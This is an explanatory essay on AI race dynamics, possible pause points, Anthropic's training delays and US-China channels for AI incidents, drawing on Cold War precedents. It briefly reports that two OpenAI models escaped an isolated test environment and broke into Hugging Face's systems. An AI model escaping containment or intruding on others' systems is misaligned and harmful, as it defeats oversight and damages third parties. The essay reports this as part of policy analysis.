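Unlike a stored nuclear warhead, AI is a product that has to earn money. AI companies pay for their chips with income from customers and money from investors, who expect that income to grow much larger. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI. A company that stopped training new models could still sell its existing ones, but if it stopped alone, it might lose customers to a competitor with a better model.

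Perhaps the biggest obstacle to stopping is the fear that whoever wins will stay ahead forever. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every field. Supporters of a race think AGI would give its owner a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take control over everyone else. A small lead might grow into such an advantage if AI helps build its own successors. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code.

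Leads in AI have been short so far. According to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. But that does not reassure a government that thinks the next lead could be permanent.

### Where could the race pause?

The AI race does have some possible pause points, though each leaves a lot of work free to continue.

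| Pause point | What outsiders can see | What carries on during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Very little without the company's help | Research, and improvements to existing models |
| Evaluation before release | Whether the company has released the model | Use of the new model inside the company |
| Chip supply | Chip factories and some shipments | Work on chips already delivered |
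| Data centre construction | Buildings and power lines | Work in existing data centres |

A large training run has a clear start, so developers could agree not to begin one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would not train models that score better than the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, though they also think companies could game it. For example, a model that had never seen the letter Z would predict ordinary text worse but might still be extremely capable. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure also misses progress made after the initial training.

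Governments have most often paused AI models at release. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how US export controls led to two Anthropic models being suspended for several weeks in 2026. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Proposals to tie pauses to test results are older. *Coordinated Pausing*, written when GPT-4 was new, proposed that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, other developers would pause related work too. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

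Checks before release don't cover models that a company never releases. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

A halt in chip supplies would be easier to enforce because so few companies can make the best chips. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC relies on American technology, Washington can block its deliveries to China, even of chips that Chinese companies designed. But the United States uses this power to slow a rival while its own companies carry on. A mutual pause would require it to cut off American buyers as well.

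Satellites can monitor the construction of large data centres, much as they once monitored missile silos. But stopping construction would not affect the computing power that companies already have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use it. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Satellites can't show what a chip is working on, so auditors would have to check that companies were keeping to the cap. The stopping points that are easiest to monitor therefore tend to leave the most research untouched.

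### The race as a game

A simple game illustrates how much a pause depends on catching cheating quickly. In each period, two rivals each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

In a single round, each side gets one point more by racing than by holding back, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing using a version in which mutual racing gives each side 2 points instead of 1.

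The rivals can do better if they expect to keep playing. Suppose they agree to pause, and if one catches the other cheating, both race forever after. Let δ be the weight each gives to the next period, so at δ = 0.8 a point next period is worth 0.8 of a point now. Let k be the number of periods a cheater can race before the other side notices.

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 4 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which adds up to (4 − 3δ^k)/(1 − δ). The pause therefore holds if

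δ^k ≥ 1/3.

At δ = 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 15. Cheating is worth 8 if the rival notices after one period, 13.9 after four and 15.1 after five, so the pause survives a detection lag of up to four periods. With more patient rivals (δ = 0.9), it would survive a lag of up to ten periods, while at δ = 0.5 even two would be too long.

In 1961 the world knew within days that the Soviet Union had resumed nuclear testing. A secret AI training run might last for months in a data centre that was already busy, so k could be much larger.

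A permanent lead would make the problem worse. Suppose four periods of racing alone are enough to win for good, and the rival also needs four periods to notice. The rival would then start racing too late to stop the cheat from winning. The cheat gets 4 in every period, for a total of 20 at a discount factor of δ = 0.8, compared with 15 for keeping the agreement.

The rule that cheating ends the pause for good also makes a false accusation very damaging. Even when the condition holds, nothing guarantees that the rivals will start to pause. If each expects the other to race, each still does best by racing. They need a way to change those expectations together, which the Geneva talks provided in 1958.

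### When the race itself could be a disaster

These payoffs leave out the risk that the race harms both sides, for example if one of them loses control of a very powerful AI system. Suppose such a disaster would subtract 20 points from each side's payoff. The table uses invented probabilities to show one side's average payoff in a single round.

| Chance of disaster | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
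|---|---|---|
| None | Pause 3, race 4 | Pause 0, race 1 |
| 10% with one racer, 12% with two | Pause 3, race 2 | Pause −2, race −1.4 |
| 10% with one racer, 20% with two | Pause 3, race 2 | Pause −2, race −3 |

In the second row, a government does best to pause if it trusts its rival to pause, and to race if it does not. Both could pause without any threat of punishment, as long as each was confident that the other would. In the third row, joining the race adds so much danger that a government should pause even if its rival does not.

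Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is so risky that it is against every country's interest. They accept that a country might be right to race if its opponent were certain to do so, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each side can influence the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall, adds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

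An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize. It calls this situation the "suicide region".

A shared risk alone doesn't support that conclusion. It makes sense if a government is sure its rival will race and thinks its own restraint would hardly reduce the danger, as in the second row, or if its leaders consider defeat as bad as extinction. Otherwise, a high enough risk should make them pause. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and two governments may be playing different games because they estimate the danger differently.

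### How much restraint was there in 2026?

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a global way to slow or pause AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company loosely modeled this on the arms control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Fudan University in Shanghai notes that the proposal required laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective checks, because a company that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

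The letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July, signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki. It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many signers he had spoken to wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself.

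By a rough count that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Support from employees of such direct competitors is striking, but signing required almost nothing of their companies, so the signatures are better evidence that people inside the race are worried than that they would stop.

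Some companies slowed down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, though no formal agreement existed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such changes were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

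On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay runs from November to January and that no security incident prompted it. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) adds that Anthropic will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new leading model in research to make later models more capable.

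Amodei called a six-week delay to a training run "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas while the training run waits, and presumably use them when it starts.

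The 14-day wait might do more, since it applies to one model after another. The group's model predicts that if Anthropic kept it up during a period of rapid AI progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay would be limited because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast AI will speed up its own development, but they suggest that delaying a single training run gains far less time than the length of the delay, while repeating a short wait with every model can gain at least the length of one wait.

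Anthropic's delay does not fit the single-round game, in which a company never gains by pausing alone. This may be because a short pause does a company little harm, or because caution has commercial benefits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief (Amodei, 2026), describes a "race to the top" in which responsible practices attract recruits and competitors then copy them. Investors do not seem to have punished the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. However, the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

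Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though his essay outlines a law to slow development. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, Lifland would resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. They disagree partly about time. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks reducing them that far will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead.

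### Is it an arms race?

Lifland and Amodei focus mainly on the companies that build the most advanced AI. Armed forces are in a different competition, and many scholars doubt that it is an arms race.

Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the military competition in AI is not an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivalry makes two countries' military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%, sometimes up to 25%. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, though he warned that it could become a contest in speed that left both sides worse off.

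By December 2025 he was calling it an "adoption competition", in which the advantage would go to whichever side learned to use the technology better. He told 80,000 Hours that the American armed forces were at least five years behind the best available AI, and perhaps ten. A lead of six to 12 months for American laboratories over Chinese ones would therefore mean nothing on the battlefield.

The war in Iran has weakened part of this argument. American forces were using Claude in their targeting system by early 2026, so the gap is much shorter than five years for at least some software. But adopting a model also means training people to use it well and changing how they work, and the school strike in Minab showed that the Pentagon still had much of this work to do.

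Charles Ferguson does call the competition an arms race. He expects superpowers will have to invest as much in AI and drones as the United States and the Soviet Union invested in nuclear weapons. If he is right, military spending could eventually meet Wallace's definition of an arms race. Ferguson also doubts that anyone could check compliance with an AI treaty, and he thinks calls for a pause are unwise.

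The choice of term affects where to look for a pause. If Scharre is right, a halt in training the most advanced models might do little to slow military competition for years, because armies already have more AI than they know how to use. The natural point for them to stop is when they decide whether to put a new system into service, because they can insist on finishing the tests first.

Armed forces do not always insist on full testing, even when no foreign competitor is close behind. The V-22 Osprey is an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. Commanders who believe that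 a rival is about to field a better AI system would have an even stronger reason to hurry.

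## Can rivals keep an AI incident from becoming a conflict?

Armed forces that rush AI into service will sometimes field a system that fails near a rival's ships or inside its networks. The rival must then decide whether the failure was an attack. A group of American and Chinese experts say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared for such moments by setting up a direct line between their leaders and agreeing on rules for ships that met at sea.

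### The Moscow hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offering a way out took almost 12 hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a faster link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of legend, to exchange typed messages over a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other translated. Text gave leaders a record and some time to think, and it couldn't be misheard. Operators sent test messages every hour.

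Leaders first used the Washington–Moscow hotline in a crisis during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and killed 34 of its crew. American carriers sent aircraft towards the ship while Soviet warships watched. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message on to Egypt. An AI incident channel would similarly let one side explain an alarming movement before the other misreads it.

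Leaders also used the hotline for threats and protests. Two days later Kosygin used it to warn of military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. In December 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter publicly called false.

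A US-Soviet agreement of September 1971 is less famous but may be more useful as a model for AI. It required each government to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and lead to war, of unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, and of interference with those systems.

### Rules for ships that get too close

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews often harassed each other at sea. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American carrier and then crashed, killing the bomber's crew.

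The US and Soviet navies negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which both governments signed in May 1972. It required ships watching the other side to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Each navy had to warn of exercises that might endanger others. Officers reported incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them.

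The American navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents were far less common than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The agreement probably helped, though relations had also improved for a time after 1972. It did not stop Soviet ships from practising attacks on American carriers in the Mediterranean during the Middle East war of October 1973, but the two fleets did not fire on each other. Such rules work best when both sides want to avoid a collision. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

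The agreement set no minimum distance and left captains to judge what was safe. An AI system could make that judgement too, but a captain on the other side would have trouble predicting it, so rules for uncrewed vehicles will probably need numerical limits, such as a minimum distance.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). They also called for prudence in developing military AI. The statement covered the decision but not the warnings, intelligence and advice that inform it.

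MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that a 2024 meeting in Geneva on broader AI issues stalled, and recommend that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts. The two governments agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American side.

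On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the mistrust around the proposal, including accusations that China had stolen AI technology. Xi met President Trump in Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

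The two governments have described their understandings differently.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", to meet by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents" | Continued dialogue on AI, joint efforts to prevent its misuse, and AI kept "under human control" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that AI makes, and no autonomous AI in "major military actions" | Better communication on AI safety risks, and AI that "always remains under human control" |

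The American wording for September comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides agreed to use the term. In the Chinese accounts, however, Xi still refers to artificial intelligence. The difference could matter if an official had to decide whether a fault in a simple drone counted as an "SI incident".

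The gap was wider in November. The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, he said no major military operation should begin without a person being involved. This much weaker rule would let a general order an offensive and leave software to choose every target. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports both remarks.

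The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions and presents human control as something Xi called for, not something the two leaders agreed to. They did agree to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but Xi uses that phrase for relations as a whole, including trade and Taiwan. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), by 杨 and 王, adds that Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy.

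Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to talk about nuclear risks, but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

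### What is still missing

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, described the channel only as a direct one for serious incidents. He expected the wider dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release.

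As of 28 November, neither the United States nor China had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). They have not said publicly who will staff the channel, how soon the other side should reply or what should happen next. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

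In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that would define incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. They would adapt existing military channels for AI accidents in the physical world. This makes sense because a naval officer needs to reach another naval officer, and economic officials run the current talks.

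*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a narrow, voluntary channel that officials use regularly. It would cover risks that both countries share, such as malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by criminals, and leave clearly hostile acts by governments to other channels. But officials often cannot tell a malfunction from a hostile act at first, which is why they need to talk. A better rule would let either side call while the cause is unknown, then move the matter to another channel once the evidence points to an attack.

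### Why a trading halt does not work in war

Circuit breakers work on an exchange because the exchange has a single record of prices, controls whether trades go through and can cancel some of them afterwards. Two navies in a clash have separate records that may contradict each other, and neither can undo the sinking of a ship. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto a resolution.

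A government can still limit how heavily its own weapons return fire. Suppose that side A fires 1.5 shots for every shot it receives, and side B fires 0.7. Each full round of replies multiplies the number of shots by the product of these two rates, so the exchange grows if the product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Here the product is 1.05, and the exchange grows slowly. If B lowers its rate to 0.5, the product falls to 0.75 and the exchange dies out, even though A has not changed its rules.

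Restraint can also protect the side that shows it. Suppose B starts the exchange by mistakenly firing ten shots. If B then fires 0.6 shots for each one it receives, A will fire 150 in total before the exchange ends. If B fires 0.5, A will fire only 60.

This works only if A is merely responding. If A is carrying out a planned attack, it will keep firing whatever B does, and B will have spared the ships that are attacking it. B may not know which A is doing, so a brake that halts all fire is much harder to accept than one that lets a ship shoot down incoming missiles but requires an officer's approval to attack the ship that launched them.

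### Distance, area and time

Armed forces could reduce accidents by agreeing on how uncrewed vehicles should behave near other forces. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an autonomous incidents agreement in 2021, modelled partly on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would make sense for the rules to cover visible behaviour, since a rival can measure a drone's distance by radar but cannot inspect its software.

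Keeping vessels farther apart gives people more time to respond. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers 500 metres in about 24 seconds and five kilometres in about four minutes, which is enough time for a captain to send a warning and hear back. But navies would find it hard to stay five kilometres apart in crowded waters.

The rules should also cover what a navy may do with a vehicle it finds. In December 2016 a Chinese crew seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines while its operators were nearby. China returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt, and the two governments had time to argue. The same act could be more dangerous if the drone carried explosives and its software treated capture as an attack.

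Governments could also limit where and for how long a weapon can act without new orders. They accepted a similar limit in the Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines, which requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the crew that laid it loses control of it. An autonomous boat could likewise stop looking for targets after an hour or on leaving a marked area. A timer still works when an enemy jams the radio, but an opponent cannot easily check that the timer is there, and a flash war could happen in less than an hour.

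### Which actions need a human?

A rule that a person must approve certain actions is clearer than a promise of human involvement. "Involvement" could mean that a person approves each target, approves a whole list, watches the system and steps in if necessary, or only turns it on. Officers in Minab and the Gulf of Tonkin were involved in decisions that still went badly wrong, and reviewers who have 20 seconds for each target may add very little.

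An agreement could list the actions that need a named officer's approval, such as firing on a crewed ship, striking another country's territory or attacking anything linked to nuclear weapons. It could also require that the officer see the evidence and have the power to refuse. Rivals could not observe the approval process, but they could ask for the approval record after an accident. Without that record, one side could blame any attack on software.

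Nuclear weapons are the obvious place to begin because the two governments have already agreed on the principle there. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear issues. Traditional arms control is doing badly. New START has expired, and the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without a consensus document.

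It has been hard to bring China into wider agreements. The international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in 2023. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 of the 100 countries attending adopted a "blueprint for action" that called for human control over nuclear use, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China did not sign, even though the document was not binding. Two months later, Xi agreed to much the same principle with Biden. China may therefore object less to the idea than to adopting it in a large forum that it did not lead, though its reasons are not public.

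The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Countries that endorse it promise to test military AI, train its users and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The first draft included a line on human control of nuclear weapons, but the final version left it out.

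### Calling weapons back

Being able to switch off a weapon helps in a crisis only if the order reaches the weapon. In the Cold War, American bombers on alert flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on, so a bomber with a broken radio would not attack. Designers could give autonomous weapons the same default, so that a drone flies home if it loses contact.

An enemy who knows this can defeat the drones by jamming their radios. Ukrainian engineers added automatic steering to drones to counter such jamming. Armies will probably refuse such a default in a war, but they could use it on peacetime patrols, when an accidental attack is the greater danger.

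Recall would also make a government's explanation easier to believe. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that a Chinese drone attacked on purpose, and Beijing says it was an accident. An innocent government would always say so, but a guilty one might say so 90% of the time, so the denial lowers the estimate only to about 47%. If Beijing also pulls back all its drones in the area, which an innocent government would do 80% of the time and a guilty one only 10%, the estimate falls to about 10%. So a channel may work much better if both sides have agreed in advance what a government should do to support its denial.

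### How much should anyone expect from a channel?

The political scientist Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the American and Chinese steps should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They do not slow AI development or change the balance of power, and nobody will verify or enforce them. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. Both governments have reason to reduce that risk even while they compete. China acknowledged in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation.

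A confidence-building measure can succeed without ending a rivalry. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is not considered a failure, even though the arms race continued. But a measure has to change what officials do in an emergency, so an announcement alone is not enough. Officials also need procedures and practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before a crisis in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

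The biggest practical worry is that one side won't answer when the other calls. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would talk to them. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

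China has also shut down talks to make a political point. It cancelled several military dialogues in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it called off a meeting on nuclear arms control to protest an American arms sale to the island, according to Heise's *USA and China*. Godek and Elmgren take the US–China maritime safety talks, which began in 1998, as evidence that regular, narrow dialogues can last. These talks have lasted, but they did not prevent the 2001 collision, and China cancelled them along with others in 2022.

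Chinese officers may sometimes stay silent because they lack the authority to answer and could get into serious trouble if they did so before the leadership had decided what happened. Some of the silence is also policy, since Chinese strategists have argued that safety arrangements encourage American forces to patrol close to China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver. A channel could ease the first problem by letting the duty officer confirm receipt and pass on basic facts, such as a ship's position, without admitting fault. Better communication will not settle the second problem, which is a dispute about where American forces should be.

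### A collision, a crash and a fake video

In the earlier hypothetical, an American uncrewed boat hits a Chinese frigate, and Chinese drones sink a second boat a minute later. A rule on how close vessels may come to each other might prevent the collision. A rule requiring human approval for attacks might save the second boat, but only if it covered attacks on uncrewed vehicles, which negotiators might well leave out. By minute 4, when fake accounts report an attack on an American destroyer, the navies could use a direct message to establish that there was a collision and that the destroyer is safe. An alert that went first to the US Treasury might arrive too late. The Americans could then order their other boats home, and China's radar operators could see for themselves that the boats were leaving.

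In a market crash, each country's regulators can already halt trading, but they need help finding out who caused the selling. If suspicious orders came from an account in Shanghai, American officials would want to learn quickly who owned it. Bessent and He are well placed to help because they handle economic policy and their staff know the regulators. But Chinese law prevents firms from giving securities records to foreign regulators without official approval, so the two governments would need to arrange access beforehand. American officials might also hesitate to call Beijing if the cause was a faulty program at an American bank, because they would be revealing a weakness while the market was still falling.

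Online influence campaigns are the least suited to the channel, because each government may suspect the other of running them and the two disagree about what counts as harm. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security. Beijing might therefore want to report AI-written criticism of the party as an incident, which Washington would not accept. They are more likely to agree on fakes with immediate military significance. If a video appeared to show a Chinese admiral announcing a blockade of Taiwan, a duty officer could confirm within minutes that no such order existed. Encrypted text messages would be safer for this than a telephone call, because AI can now imitate an admiral's voice.

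## Could limits on the AI race be agreed and checked?

A channel for AI incidents helps two governments once something has gone wrong, but it doesn't limit what they build. Limits on the race itself are harder to agree on because each side has to give something up and check that the other has too. This checking is called verification, and some proposals need much more of it than others.

| Proposal | What it limits | Who must agree | How cheating might show | What happens then |
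|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military arms control | Particular weapons and uses | Rival governments | Inspections, spying, evidence after an attack | Protests, sanctions or the end of the treaty |
| Limits on training | The size, timing or use of new models | One country's lawmakers, or several governments for a wider limit | Chip records and inspectors inside companies | Penalties at home; between states, the end of the deal |
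| Threatened sabotage | Attempts to dominate through AI | Nobody, though both sides must understand the threat | Spying | A cyber attack or an air strike |
| Denial of chips | A rival's computing power | The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines | Customs checks and smuggling investigations | Prosecutions and tighter controls |

### Limits on military uses

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American government laboratory, discuss diplomatic limits on military AI that seriously threatens public safety, deterrence or the balance of power. They draw mainly on nuclear treaties, which depend on physical measurements. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring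 neutrons from the warheads, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

No instrument can do this for software, or distinguish a drone that waits for an officer's approval from a physically identical one that does not. Researchers can partly work out what happens inside a model, but Fujimoto and Benz say the methods for doing so don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and see voluntary confidence-building measures as more practical for now.

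Niall Ferguson wants an agreement much sooner. The Soviet Union waited to negotiate until it had caught up, but he argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. He also proposes that the two countries stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to do with nuclear weapons. But that treaty was signed in 1968, ten years after Ireland first proposed it, and Ferguson cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Negotiators would therefore have to write rules for abilities that no model has yet.

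China might also see such a deal as a way to keep it permanently behind, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Ferguson's argument works only if China fears an attack more than it fears staying behind.

A ban without checks is risky. In 1972 governments banned biological weapons but arranged no inspections. The Soviet Union signed, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. It also built a large radar in Siberia that broke the treaty on missile defences, but American satellites found it in 1983, before it was finished. Six years later, Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Military AI is much more like the biological programme than the radar, because a government can hide it inside ordinary buildings.

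### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Limits on training would apply to AI companies before armies get their models. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that work on safety could keep up. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. His November essay outlines an American law with five parts:

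- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new leading model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- **Outside tests.** Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with roughly the same access as its employees.
- **A waiting period.** A company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next.
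- **Power to block.** The government could stop a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, after following a set procedure.

The waiting period is meant to stop AI models from building their own successors, each faster than the last, without people understanding what is happening. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 March, it could not use the model to improve later ones until 30 April at the earliest, or 30 May if the wait were 90 days. The wait alone would not stop the company from selling the model or using it for safety work.

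Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that such a wait, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that could do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates with wide uncertainty, based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

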